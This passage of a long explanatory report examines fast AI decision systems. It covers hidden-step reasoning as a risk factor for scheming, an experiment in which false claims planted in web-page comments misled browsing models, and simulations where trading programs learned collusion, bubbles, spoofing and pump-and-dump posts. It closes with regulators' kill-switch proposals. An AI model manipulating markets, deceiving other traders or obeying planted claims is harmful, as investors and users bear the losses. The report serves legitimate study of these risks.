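He compared problems of different difficulty by estimating how long each would take a typical participant in the AIME, a selective American maths competition for school students. He then calculated each model's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of problem that it solves in half of cases. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes. The horizon had been doubling about every nine months. If that continued, the best models a year later would solve half of the problems that take a participant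 about nine minutes.

The human times are the weakest part of the method, because Greenblatt had Opus 4.5 itself estimate them (with reasoning allowed). He thought the estimates looked reasonable but that timing real people would be better. If the model overestimated all the times by half, the true horizon would be a little over two minutes, though the doubling time would stay about the same.

He also found that models do better when the prompt repeats the problem. Five copies raised Opus 4.5's score from 45 to 51 per cent, and meaningless filler, such as counting to 300, helped about as much. Neither gives the model new information or much more serial depth, so the extra text probably helps by letting the network do more calculations in parallel.

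With time to reason, the same model could do far more. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, put the model's time horizon at several hours on tasks that mostly involve software and research. A METR researcher wrote that the true figure could be 3.5 hours or 6.5. That is roughly 60 to 110 times as long as 3.5 minutes.

The comparison is very rough. The METR tasks also let a model use tools and see the results of its actions, so reasoning does not account for the whole gap. But METR found fairly similar horizons for maths and software when models could reason, so the gap is unlikely to come only from comparing different subjects.

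Greenblatt is interested in this ability because he is concerned about misalignment. He regards opaque reasoning as a key risk factor for scheming, in which an AI system works towards aims that it hides from its developers. Solving school maths problems that would take a person a few minutes is much simpler than scheming. But these problems can take several steps, none of which the model shows, and that is much more reasoning than the reassurance about split-second systems allows for.

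### Models that skip reasoning

In the autumn of 2026, companies began selling language models designed to return decisions directly. TypeSafe AI's Jev, OpenAI's Luna Decisions and Microsoft's Decision-1 take a situation and a list of options, and return a choice with a probability. One use is controlling a web browser, where software carries out each choice straight away.

*Too Fast to Doubt?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested four of these models, including two versions of Jev, on 1,440 simple calculations. Each task was a web page with some figures, a comment from an outsider and two to four buttons. The models chose the right button 91 per cent of the time on average when the comment was harmless.

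The researchers then put one of two kinds of false claim in the comment. Suppose the page gives A = 2 and B = 3, and the model must click "True" if A is greater than B.

- A false conclusion states that someone has verified that A is greater than B.
- False evidence states that A really means −2 and B really means −3, from which the model can work out the wrong answer for itself.

On average, at least one of the two claims led the models to the attacker's chosen answer in 81.2 per cent of tasks. False conclusions worked better on hard problems, where the models could not easily check the answer, while false evidence worked better on easy ones, because the models were good enough at arithmetic to follow the false premise to the wrong result.

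The models' stated confidence was little help in spotting errors. When Jev 1.13 was shown false conclusions, its accuracy fell to 37 per cent, but it still gave its choices an average probability of 83 per cent, so a rule that accepts only confident answers would let many of the errors through. Telling the models to weigh outside claims cautiously made false conclusions less effective, but made false evidence more effective against three of the four models. Telling them to ignore comments altogether worked better, though a browser often has to read comments to complete a task.

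Li and colleagues also compared Luna Decisions with GPT-6 Luna, a general-purpose model built on the same base that can reason before it answers. They used 48 of the tasks, each with both kinds of false claim, for a total of 96 misleading pages. With the cautious instruction, Luna Decisions chose correctly on 37 pages (38.5 per cent). GPT-6 Luna wrote about 28 tokens of reasoning on average and chose correctly on 92 (95.8 per cent). Its average response time was 1.94 seconds, compared with 0.29 seconds for Luna Decisions.

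Reasoning probably deserves only part of the credit. Li and colleagues also ran GPT-6 Luna with reasoning switched off, and the attacks already succeeded much less often:

| Model, with the cautious instruction | Attacks that succeeded, out of 96 |
|---|---|
| Luna Decisions | 49 |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 19 |
| GPT-6 Luna, about 28 tokens of reasoning | 4 |

Switching to the general-purpose model produced two thirds of the improvement, even without written reasoning. Some of the weakness must therefore come from how OpenAI built or trained the direct-decision version, and a better design might reduce it without the delay of reasoning. Adding short reasoning removed most of the remaining errors, although 48 tasks is a small sample.

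These models were gullible rather than misaligned. They were trying to answer the user's question and failed because someone deceived them. Gullibility may be just as dangerous as misalignment in a fast system with an opponent, because an enemy would have every reason to deceive it. Patriot's crew and computer misidentified a Tornado as a missile even though nobody was trying to fool them.

### Which deadlines leave room for what

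A result from chess or browsing can apply to a fast domain only if the system can produce its answer in the time available. The experimental times below were measured on particular machines, so they are only a rough guide.

| System or task | Time for one decision |
|---|---|
| Fastest high-frequency trading | Microseconds |
| Leela's policy network | 4 milliseconds |
| Swift's policy | 8 milliseconds |
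| The chess transformer | 57 milliseconds |
| Luna Decisions | 0.16 to 0.29 seconds |
| GPT-6 Luna with a short chain of thought | 1.8 to 1.9 seconds |
| Approving each shot at 20 missiles in a minute | 3 seconds |
| Automated cyber defence | Seconds to minutes |
| The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado | About a minute |

Step 1 holds up best in the fastest trading. With ten microseconds to act, even Swift's policy would be 800 times too slow on the drone's computer, and Luna Decisions would be more than 15,000 times too slow. Faster hardware could make a small network much faster. Swift's policy needs only about 21,000 multiplications, and only about 25 steps have to run one after another. If each step took a nanosecond and enough circuits worked in parallel, it could in principle answer in about 25 nanoseconds.

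A large language model's serial depth sets a minimum response time that parallel hardware cannot reduce. At a nanosecond per step, the 11,662 steps counted for the largest Gemma 3 model would take almost 12 microseconds, even if moving its billions of parameters took no time. In practice, moving them makes such models far slower. A trading program that must respond in ten microseconds can therefore contain a small learned policy but not a large language model. A slower model can still set the limits or targets that the fast program follows.

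Step 1 fails in missile defence and cyber defence because any of the networks in the table can run in a few seconds, and a language model can write a fairly long chain of thought in a minute. As with Patriot, the deadline doesn't explain why such software is simple.

Step 2 is wrong as a general rule, even where step 1 holds. Swift used very little computation for each command and still flew better than champions, because the computation needed to find a good policy had been done earlier, in training. A short decision time therefore does not show that a policy is crude or that its behaviour will be easy to predict.

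The idea behind step 2 is still partly right. Without time to reason, the chess networks lost badly to programs that searched, Opus 4.5 managed minutes of work instead of hours, and the direct-decision models were misled by claims that a few words of reasoning would often have exposed. So a fast policy is less likely than a slower system to invent a long, original plan while running. It could still follow a harmful strategy that was rewarded in training, since it would not need to work that strategy out again.

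Giving a system more time to think also leaves less time to act in the fields where deception matters most. GPT-6 Luna took about 1.7 seconds longer to answer than Luna Decisions. A Scud would travel almost three kilometres in that time. A Patriot crew with a minute to decide could accept that delay, but a battery with three seconds for each missile would lose more than half its time.

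## Trading programs that learn to collude and manipulate prices

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether trading programs would learn to collude during training. The programs were little more than tables of numbers, yet pairs of them learned to hold back from competing with each other, as members of a cartel do. Nobody had told them to do this, and they could not exchange messages.

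### The simulated market

Dou and colleagues built a simulated market from a model that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985. In each period the participants trade a new asset, such as an option about to expire, and learn its true value at the end. There are four kinds of participant:

- Speculators know the asset's true value in advance. The learning programs play this part, and there are usually two of them.
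- Noise traders buy and sell at random. They represent people who trade for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, such as needing cash.
- Outside investors ignore news about the asset. They buy more when it looks cheap compared with its usual value and less when it looks expensive.
- A market maker sets the price. It sees the total orders from speculators and noise traders but cannot tell them apart.

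A speculator that knows the asset is worth more than usual should buy it, but each purchase raises the price for both speculators. Suppose the asset is worth 1 more than usual, there is no noise, and each unit the speculators buy raises the price by 1/500, roughly the figure in the researchers' main setting.

| First speculator buys | Second speculator buys | Price rises by | First speculator's profit | Second speculator's profit |
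|---|---|---|---|---|
| 167 | 167 | 0.67 | 55.6 | 55.6 |
| 125 | 125 | 0.50 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| 187.5 | 125 | 0.625 | 70.3 | 46.9 |

The two speculators earn the highest joint profit if they act as a cartel and each buy 125. But either one could then earn more by buying 187.5 while the other stayed at 125. If each keeps adjusting to the other, they reach the competitive outcome, where each buys about 167 and neither can gain by changing its own order. They earn less than they would as a cartel, but the price is more accurate because it reflects two thirds of the good news instead of half.

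### Q-learning

The programs choose their orders by Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table of "Q-values", which estimate how much profit each order will bring, now and later, in a given situation. A situation consists of the last period's price and true value, plus the current true value. With 31 possible prices, 10 possible values and 15 possible orders, the table has 31 × 10 × 10 × 15 = 46,500 entries, about twice as many numbers as the racing drone's policy had.

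To act, the program finds its current situation in the table and picks the order with the highest Q-value. Sometimes it tries a random order instead, often at first and then less and less. After each period it updates the one entry it used:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + ρ × best Q in the next situation)

The learning rate α sets the weight of the latest result, and ρ sets the weight of future profits. The researchers mostly used α = 0.01 and ρ = 0.95. They chose a high ρ to represent high-frequency trading, where the next trade comes so soon that its profit is worth almost as much as the current trade's.

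Suppose that a large order has a Q-value of 1,000. The program places the order and earns 60, and the best Q-value in the next situation is 1,020. Then:

new Q = 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × (60 + 0.95 × 1,020) = 1,000.29

Now suppose that noise traders happened to buy heavily at the same moment, so the price jumped and the program lost 200:

new Q = 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × (−200 + 0.95 × 1,020) = 997.69

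If a smaller order in the same situation has a Q-value of 999, the program will choose the smaller order next time, even though the loss was only bad luck.

The formula has no term for the other speculator, which affects each program only through the price. The researchers ran each setting 1,000 times and continued each run until no program had changed its strategy for a million periods. This took between 20 million and 50 billion periods.

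### Collusion through price triggers

When a market has little noise and many outside investors, the last price is a good indicator of how much the speculators traded. In these markets the programs learned a price-trigger strategy. They placed small orders as long as the last price had moved only modestly, and large ones after it had moved too far. If one program traded aggressively, both did so in the next period, which reduced both programs' profits. Economists call this response punishment, though the programs had no concept of a rival or of a broken agreement.

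Dou and colleagues explain how trial and error leads to this strategy:

1. Early on, both programs trade mostly at random. Against a random opponent, large orders do better on average, so they get higher Q-values.
2. As the random trading fades, both programs place large orders. The price moves a long way and profits are poor, so the Q-values for situations that follow a large price move end up low.
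3. A large order after a modest price leads into one of these poor situations, so its Q-value falls too. The programs rarely try small orders at this stage, so the Q-values of small orders barely change and eventually become the highest.
4. Both programs switch to small orders after a modest price. Their profits rise, which raises the Q-values of small orders further.

The researchers then forced one of the trained programs to trade more aggressively for one period. It earned more than usual, at the other's expense. In the next period both traded aggressively and earned less than usual, and this punishment then faded.

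The researchers also added unexpected noise orders. Orders equal to 0.25 per cent of a program's usual order caused no reaction on average, but those of 2.5, 11.5 and 15 per cent all caused reactions of similar size, which suggests a threshold. When the researchers removed the last price from the programs' inputs, the collusion disappeared.

With little noise, the programs earned about 10 per cent more than they would have by competing, or about three quarters of the extra profit available to a perfect cartel. They colluded more strongly when they gave more weight to future profits, as expected if the threat of later punishment sustains the collusion.

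### Collusion through bad luck

Price triggers do not work when there is a lot of noise trading or there are few outside investors, because the price then reveals too little about what the speculators did. The programs still earned profits above the competitive level in these markets, but for a different reason.

After an unlucky loss, a program lowers the Q-value of the order it placed and may stop choosing it. It then gathers little new evidence about that order, so the low estimate can persist. A lucky gain has no lasting effect, because the program keeps choosing the order until ordinary results bring the estimate back down. Large orders lose the most when noise pushes the price the wrong way, so the programs tend to abandon them. Both programs end up trading cautiously, as members of a cartel would.

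The programs in these markets did not punish each other for trading aggressively. When the researchers forced one program to do so, it earned more and the other lost out, but both returned to their earlier trading in the next period. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", in contrast to the "artificial intelligence" of the price triggers. Goldstein told Fortune (2025) that the programs stop acting aggressively either way, "and in the long run, it's good for them".

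| Market | How the programs collude | Average profit per program | Who pays for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little noise, many outside investors | Price triggers | About 54 | Outside investors, who lose about 108 |
| Heavy noise, many outside investors | Learning bias | About 54 | Outside investors, who lose 88, and noise traders, who lose 20 |
| Few outside investors | Learning bias | About 0.54 | Mostly noise traders |

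Most of this profit came from knowing the asset's value in advance. With little noise, the programs would have earned about 49 each by competing, and collusion added only about 5. Collusion also harmed the wider market by reducing liquidity, making prices less informative and leaving them further from the asset's true value. At medium levels of noise, neither kind of collusion worked as well, and profits were closer to the competitive level.

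This kind of collusion is more of a problem with cruder programs than with better ones. A lower learning rate weakens the bias, because the program averages over more results before giving up on an order, though it also needs much longer to train. In one extension, the programs chose their own learning rates. They could settle on high rates, which increased both programs' profits even though they learned less well.

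### Programs that plan ahead and create bubbles

The same three researchers later studied programs that plan. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Itay Goldstein describes the original programs as reactive because they only respond to earlier outcomes. The new ones have a planning module that helps them anticipate how an action now will change the situations they face later.

The new market also includes trend followers, who buy after a price rise and sell after a fall. Other traders would normally profit by correcting a wrong price, but in this market they have limited means to do so. The programs learned to exploit the trend followers:

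1. Good news raises the asset's true value.
2. The programs buy heavily at the same time and push the price above that value.
3. Trend followers see the rise and buy too.
4. The programs sell what they bought, and the price falls back to the true value.

The same strategy works in reverse, with the programs driving the price too low. The reactive programs did not do this.

Coordinating a bubble is harder than trading less. Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, identifies two obstacles. Once a large bubble has formed, each speculator could gain by breaking the joint plan and selling before the others. If a speculator breaks the plan early and so prevents a large bubble from forming, the others have few ways to punish it. The planning programs overcame both obstacles by learning a combination of price-trigger rules, again without communicating.

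They did so when trend following was strong. Dou reports that they significantly amplified the market's fragility, and Goldstein shows a price path that overshoots and then returns. Neither summary quantifies the effect, so it is unclear how large these bubbles would be compared with ordinary price swings.

Learning programs can also suppress bubbles. In *Once Burned, Twice Shy?*, Zhu, Vyetrenko and colleagues (2023) trained some programs in simulated markets with bubbles and others in markets without them. Programs that had not experienced bubbles followed short-term trends and amplified later bubbles. Those that had experienced them traded on the asset's value instead, and tended to suppress bubbles or sometimes prevented them. Dou and colleagues' results may differ because their programs could learn to sell together at a profit.

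### A trading program that writes posts

The programs described so far could only place orders. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, let a trading program post on social media as well. About every 30 seconds, a neural network chose how many shares to buy or sell and a sentiment, from extremely negative to extremely positive. A small language model then wrote a post about the share with that sentiment. The program's only reward was the percentage change in the value of its portfolio.

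A second trader in the simulation read a sample of posts about once a minute, used another model to classify them as positive, neutral or negative, and traded in the direction of the prevailing mood. Byrd ran the experiment offline, with real Nasdaq order records and an invented social media feed, to avoid accidentally committing securities fraud.

The program learned to raise its profit by manipulating the mood of its posts. In one example, the language model wrote that Apple was about to have "a MAJOR MOONSHOT". When a person exaggerates the prospects of a share they own to sell it at a higher price, this is a "pump and dump" scheme, which is fraud in the United States.

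Byrd made this fairly easy for the program. He built the second trader to be open to manipulation, and the posts could affect the program's reward only by influencing other traders. But a firm could create the same conditions by accident if it connected a trading program to a language model that publishes market commentary. The program had a strict position limit of 1,000 shares, but that limit didn't restrict its posts. The program is a small version of Drexler's money-maximizer, which could manipulate the news.

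Programs have also learned to manipulate markets solely by placing orders. Byrd showed in 2022 that a reinforcement learning program could discover spoofing, the practice Sarao admitted to, as the most profitable policy. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) reports that Shearer and colleagues trained a program to maximize profit and it learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, misleading others about market conditions.

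How a firm trains and tests its program affects whether it would notice such behavior. *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (2020) describes a trading program trained by a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most successful strategies and varies them. The program discovered manipulation when its trades moved the simulated price, but not when it trained on past prices, which its trades could not move. A program that looks harmless in a backtest, which is a test on past prices, could therefore still learn to manipulate a market that responds to its trades.

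### What a frozen policy can still do

Dou and colleagues' experiments are a good test of Drexler's argument that fixed functions cannot collude, because the programs adapted to one another only during training. By the time of the shock tests, each program's strategy had stayed the same for a million periods, and it still punished aggressive trading. A firm that stops its program from learning would not stop it from colluding, because the program takes the last price as an input and its table already contains the response.

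A frozen program can no longer form a new arrangement. Suppose a firm replaced one of the two programs with a more aggressive one. With little noise, the remaining program would keep responding aggressively to large price moves, whether or not this was still profitable. With heavy noise, it would keep trading cautiously and lose profit to the new program. So Drexler was right about what fixed functions cannot do once they are in use, but his argument does not cover functions that adapted to one another beforehand.

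The experiments mostly support his view that collusion is easier among a few similar participants who can observe one another. With little noise, collusion weakened as the number of programs rose from four to nine, and it disappeared when the programs could not see the last price. Similarity mattered less than he might have expected, since programs with very different learning rates still colluded.

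### How much carries over to real markets

The simulated market is much simpler than a real one, with one asset at a time, a handful of speculators and fixed odds. Dou and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept. They also point out that giving the programs very little memory made collusion harder, and that programs with longer histories colluded more. The results held when the market maker used Q-learning too.

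Goldstein goes further and considers the results quite credible for real markets, because people may behave differently when they know they are in an experiment, but a trading program does not. This answers only part of the objection. The program may behave the same way in the same market, but a real market has different participants and changing conditions.

In workshop slides that share the paper's title, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Hao Yang doubted that firms would train programs for so long or have enough data to do it. At one period a second, even 20 million periods would take more than three years of US trading days. At one period a millisecond, they would fit into a single day, so faster trading could in principle give programs the experience they need much sooner. But in the model, the asset's true value becomes known at the end of each period,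 and in real markets that does not happen every millisecond.

A firm could instead train its program in a simulator, as the researchers did. But the programs in their experiments trained together. Rival firms would normally train theirs separately, so the programs might not have compatible price triggers. Dou and colleagues suggest that firms may end up with similar programs anyway because they build on the same underlying models, but similar programs might not learn to collude unless they also learned from each other's trades.

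More sophisticated trading programs do not always collude. In *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025) used reinforcement learning to train neural networks in a market modelled on ten US shares. The researchers prevented collusion by hiding from the programs any information that depended on past trades. The programs made prices more accurate and the market more liquid, though by less than perfectly informed traders would have. With more programs in the market, each one traded too aggressively, the opposite of what a cartel does. Each program's trial-and-error trades also added noise to the prices the others were learning from.

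People might also take advantage of the programs. *Trading against Algorithms* (Banerjee and Szydlowski, 2025) uses a mathematical model of a Q-learning trader facing rational investors who anticipate its behaviour. The investors profit from its lack of sophistication. Prices become more volatile, but investors can still be better off on average because the program supplies liquidity. The model has only one program, so it does not address collusion between programs or contradict Dou and colleagues. Goldstein (2026) also told a European Central Bank forum that people may keep an advantage over trading programs in many cases.

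Nobody has yet shown that learning programs collude in live financial markets. Fair Observer's *How AI-Powered Collusion in Stock Trading Could Hurt Price Formation* (2023) reported no evidence of it. Goldstein says researchers still lack data on which traders use which algorithms, so they could easily miss any collusion. The closest real-world evidence that Dou and colleagues cite is a study linking pricing algorithms to collusion among German petrol stations. Collusion is easier there than in a large share market because petrol prices are public and each station has few local rivals.

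None of these experiments depends on split-second speed. Byrd's program acted every 30 seconds, and the periods in Dou and colleagues' market have no fixed length. But a Q-learning program only has to find the largest of 15 numbers, which a computer can do within the ten-microsecond limit that rules out a large language model. These policies are therefore as simple and fast as the reassurance assumes, but they still colluded.

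### Whether this is misalignment

The programs maximized profit, as instructed. Whether they were misaligned depends on what their owners wanted, and a firm presumably wants to make its profit legally.

The clearest cases are the planned bubbles and Byrd's posts. A firm that asked its program for profit and got a pump-and-dump scheme would be in much the same position as the researchers whose boat went round in circles. This would be emergent misalignment, because nobody wrote the strategy into the program as somebody did with the fund's selling rule in 2010. If the owner was willing to break the law, the program would be aligned with its owner but would harm everyone else in the market.

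Price-trigger collusion is a less clear case because it may not be illegal. Goldstein explains that regulators have traditionally looked for explicit communication or intent before acting against collusion, and these programs have neither. A firm might not object to a program that legally earned it 10 per cent more, but the collusion would still harm other investors in the way competition rules are meant to prevent.

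The learning bias does not really fit the definition, because the programs are not competent. Each has wrongly learned to avoid orders that would earn it more. This is closer to a malfunction, and it is profitable only because the other program has the same fault.

Collusion of either kind is also system-level behaviour because it requires more than one program, so a firm could test its own program thoroughly and find nothing wrong. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) argues more generally that "well-behaved" individual AI agents can still produce bad results as a group.

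In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, the economist Markus Brunnermeier (2026) worries that people will not be able to detect misalignment in financial AI agents, because they cannot understand how the agents decide or verify their objectives from outside. This seems too pessimistic for programs as simple as these. Dou and colleagues exposed the price triggers by forcing one program to deviate from its usual behavior and watching the response. A firm could try the same test with its own program, but in a live market thousands of other trades would make the response much harder to see.

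## What trading firms and regulators reported in 2025 and 2026

Learning programs have colluded and manipulated prices in simulated markets, so it matters whether firms use similar programs to trade real money. Firms have commercial reasons to keep their methods secret, and the most detailed public accounts come from industry bodies and regulators. They describe layered systems in which a simple program may place each order, but slower, more sophisticated models influence what it does.

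### One order, four layers

The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB) is a private body that brings together banks, trading firms and their clients to agree on good practice. FMSB's *AI in Trading* (2026), which draws on discussions with its members, includes a case study of a currency dealer. The FMSB made up the dealer to illustrate how such a system works:

1. Language models read news, central bank data and analysts' reports, and turn them into numerical signals.
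2. Forecasting models combine these signals with market data to predict prices. Other models estimate the dealer's risk and the cost of trading.
3. Algorithms, some trained by reinforcement learning, adjust the prices offered to clients and decide how, where and when to trade.
4. Automatic controls check each trade against limits on price, size and the dealer's total position.

Suppose the dealer normally buys euros at $1.10000 and sells them at $1.10020 (these numbers are invented too). A language model spends two seconds reading a statement from the European Central Bank and gives it a score of +0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1, because the statement seems good for the euro. A forecasting model combines the score with recent trades and predicts a rise of $0.00005 over the next half minute. The pricing algorithm then raises both of the dealer's prices by $0.00003. If a client sells the dealer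 €5 million, the dealer pays $1.10003 per euro, or $150 more in total than before the change.

The last check is simple arithmetic. If the dealer already holds €42 million and its limit is €50 million, the €5 million purchase goes through because the new total is €47 million. If the client had offered €10 million, the control would have blocked the trade, whatever the models predicted, because the total would have been €52 million.

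Nearly all the reasoning happened before the client's order arrived. The objectives also came from different people:

| Layer | Rough time per decision | Objective | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Seconds | Score each text correctly | Staff who wrote its instructions |
| Forecasting model | Milliseconds to seconds | Predict prices accurately | Researchers |
| Pricing and execution | Microseconds to milliseconds | Earn more, or trade more cheaply | Developers who wrote the reward |
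| Limits | Microseconds | Stay below fixed ceilings | Risk managers |

Only the third layer has an objective with no natural upper limit, so that is where a program is most likely to learn profitable behaviour that nobody wanted. At the fastest firms, the last two layers may run on programmable chips, which can respond faster than ordinary software.

According to the FMSB, language models are kept several steps away from clients and exchanges because they are slow. If a model spends two seconds reading, a program that acts every ten microseconds could make 200,000 decisions in that time. But the fast program doesn't have to wait, because it can look up the model's latest score in memory almost instantly.

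Delay is also a problem for trading agents built from language models. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a review of 185 studies, lists it as one of the main obstacles, along with errors that spread from one step to the next and strategies that stop working. Eighty of the studies tested systems that chose their own trades, but only 47 of those reported explicit trading costs. A strategy that trades often can look profitable when a study leaves out those costs, so this research is weak evidence that firms would want such agents in live markets.

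### Regression and neural networks

The best evidence that the fastest programs are simple comes from a survey by the AFM, the Dutch markets regulator, of firms that trade with their own money. A footnote in *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), a speech by Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England, summarises the results. Machine learning was common, but the firms mostly used linear and logistic regression rather than neural networks. They fed these models recent price trends, volatility, and the size and balance of standing orders, but left out information about what an asset was really worth.

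A linear regression of this kind might look like this:

predicted price change = *a* × (buy orders − sell orders) + *b* × recent trend + *c* × recent volatility

Training sets *a*, *b* and *c*. Each forecast then takes three multiplications and two additions, which a chip can finish in well under a microsecond. A person can read the formula and see what would make it predict a fall. The model is learned, but it is about as simple as split-second systems are said to be. Most firms in the survey thought reinforcement learning might be promising in the future.

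By April 2026 the AFM was describing more sophisticated models. Its report *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) says market makers use "self-learning" models to forecast prices and orders over short periods, and brokers use AI to choose between exchanges and split up large orders. It also says fully autonomous trading by AI agents is not widespread. The FMSB agrees that AI mostly supplies forecasts and estimates to conventional trading code. Both accounts are general, so it is still unclear how many firms use deep neural networks in live trading, or how large those networks are.

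Hall described a compromise that he understood was already common. A firm uses deep learning to search for new trading signals, then writes them into a simpler and more predictable program. For example, a network might find that prices tend to fall after three events occur together, and the firm could turn this into a one-line rule.

Hall considered this less dangerous than letting the network trade, and he is probably right, because staff can test a one-line rule much more thoroughly. But they may not know why the rule works, so they could struggle to predict when it will stop working.

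### How many firms use AI agents

In June 2026 the Reuters journalist Seers reported that 52 per cent of finance firms were already using agentic AI, which can carry out a series of actions by itself. The figure comes from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), which surveyed 352 firms between October 2025 and January 2026. The firms included banks, insurers and payment companies, so most of the answers had little to do with split-second trading.

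The 52 per cent also includes firms that were only piloting agents, which made up 29 per cent of all the firms. The other 23 per cent had got further. The firms assessed themselves. They also volunteered for the survey, so those keen on AI were probably more likely to take part. Over a third had 50 employees or fewer.

In *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June 2026, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks, such as research, though this could change quickly. Her source was the FMSB's review, so her speech does not independently confirm its findings. The FMSB's members also have an interest in appearing cautious, since the review argues that there is no clear need yet for separate rules on AI.

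A British survey from October 2026 offers some independent support. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms' conduct, published it as *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). It found that 86 per cent of firms had adopted AI but made limited use of it for autonomous trading, according to Jakubowski (2026), in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) gives the results by how much freedom firms allowed their agents:

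| What firms let agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% |
| Act within defined restrictions | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

About 100 firms completed the full survey, so the 2 per cent is roughly two firms. Fewer than a tenth expected agents to execute trades within the next year. These details come from *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that retells a Financial Times report. The article also says that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself.

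That last claim is hard to reconcile with the FMSB's statement that many firms rely on automated processes for most of their trading decisions, unless "AI" has a narrow meaning. The banks and funds presumably meant AI agents, not all their trading software. A chatbot that summarises research would count as AI in such a survey, but a regression that triggers a million trades a day might not. Surveys of AI adoption can therefore miss the fastest programs.

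Counting firms can also be misleading. Just 16 accounts made up about a third of E-mini trading before the Flash Crash. If one firm of that size let a learned policy control its orders, the market might change even though the adoption figures would hardly move.

### The Bank of England's warnings

Hall is an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole. In his 2024 speech, he imagined two "deep trading agents", neural networks that choose trading strategies and carry them out. He stressed that he was describing a possible future and had not seen such agents in the market.

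The first, Val, trades on what assets are really worth. Hall worried that Val might be brittle. Researchers had shown in 2014 that an imperceptible change to an image of a panda could make a neural network confidently label it a gibbon. A tiny change in prices might likewise switch Val from "buy" to "strong sell", and staff could not easily tell whether the switch was a mistake or a response to something important. If many firms adopted the same kind of model, they might all sell at once.

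The second, Flo, trades on what other traders are about to do. Flo might learn that unstable markets offer the biggest profits, and so act to make shocks worse. Nobody would notice on an ordinary day, because Flo would have no shock to amplify. Amplifying shocks would be emergent misalignment if Flo's owners wanted only lawful profit. It is a more serious possibility than brittleness because Flo would be trading competently.

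Hall acknowledged that people can cause the same problems. He compared Val to Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with Nobel prize-winning founders that nearly collapsed in 1998 after many traders copied its trading style. Human traders can also profit by making a shock worse, and the law on market abuse already covers this. But Hall thought that traders' different ways of thinking give a market some protection, which it could lose if they all relied on similar networks.

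In October 2025 Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. In January 2026 the committee accused the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority of a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public to potentially serious harm, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. The Bank disagreed and replied in a letter that it was already running simulations and studying how AI agents might copy one another's trades, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

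In June, Breeden warned that agents responding to the same triggers could amplify volatility, especially if their objectives drifted from their original goals or from public policy. She called this a form of the misalignment problem. A firm has a strong incentive to correct drift from its own goals, but much less reason to correct drift from the public's goals when the drift is profitable.

In November, Hall warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). He had also raised collusion and amplified shocks in 2024, citing Dou and colleagues' simulated market. According to Business Quarter, the Financial Policy Committee judged in November that firms still made limited use of AI agents in systemically important functions, and that agents could cause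 harm together even if each worked as intended.

The Bank's tone has therefore changed more than its evidence about markets. Breeden said its officials became more worried partly because AI was improving faster than they expected. That is a good reason to prepare, but their warnings are about what trading agents could do, not reports of misaligned agents in live markets.

The AFM describes an episode from April 2025, when a false post on X claimed that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause on tariffs. Within minutes the S&P 500 went from a fall of 4.7 per cent to a gain of 3.4 per cent, and it dropped back when the White House denied the rumour. The AFM attributes the swing to a feedback loop that included trading models. But people also had good reason to buy on that news, and the AFM does not separate their trades from the programs', so the models' part in the swing is unclear.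 If models did react, they treated the false post as true, as the web-browsing models did with false comments.

### Kill switches and built-in rules

Hall wanted every firm that uses a deep trading agent to have a kill switch for it. Breeden raised the possibility of a market-wide guardrail that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The Bank has not decided whether to introduce one. It is studying agents in simulated markets with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank, partly to find out which designs make agents follow the herd.

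A market-wide switch would resemble the pauses that exchanges already use and have the same main drawback, which is that people with good reasons to trade would have to wait. Stopping only AI orders would require regulators to identify them first, and it could make a crash worse because many of the standing orders that cushion a fall come from programs.

Even a single firm's off switch is harder to design when its trading system has layers. If the currency dealer turned off its language model, the model's last score, +0.6, would stay in memory, and the pricing algorithm might keep acting on it for hours, so the dealer would need a rule that discards old scores. If the dealer turned off only the pricing algorithm, it might leave outdated prices on offer for clients to exploit.

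Kill switches would do little about collusion, because programs that avoid competing raise trading costs slightly every day without causing a sudden market movement that would prompt someone to use the switch.

Breeden and Hall both suggested building public goals into the agents. Hall proposed training agents on the regulators' rule book, then testing whether they treated following the rules as a goal in itself or only avoided getting caught. This could help with spoofing, where the rule is fairly clear, but a goal such as market stability is harder to train for because a single program can rarely determine how much its trades contributed to a price swing. The AFM also warns that harmful behaviour may survive such constraints, and that later training can weaken them. A firm that retrains its program every night would need to repeat the tests every night.

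### Pressure on the slower layers

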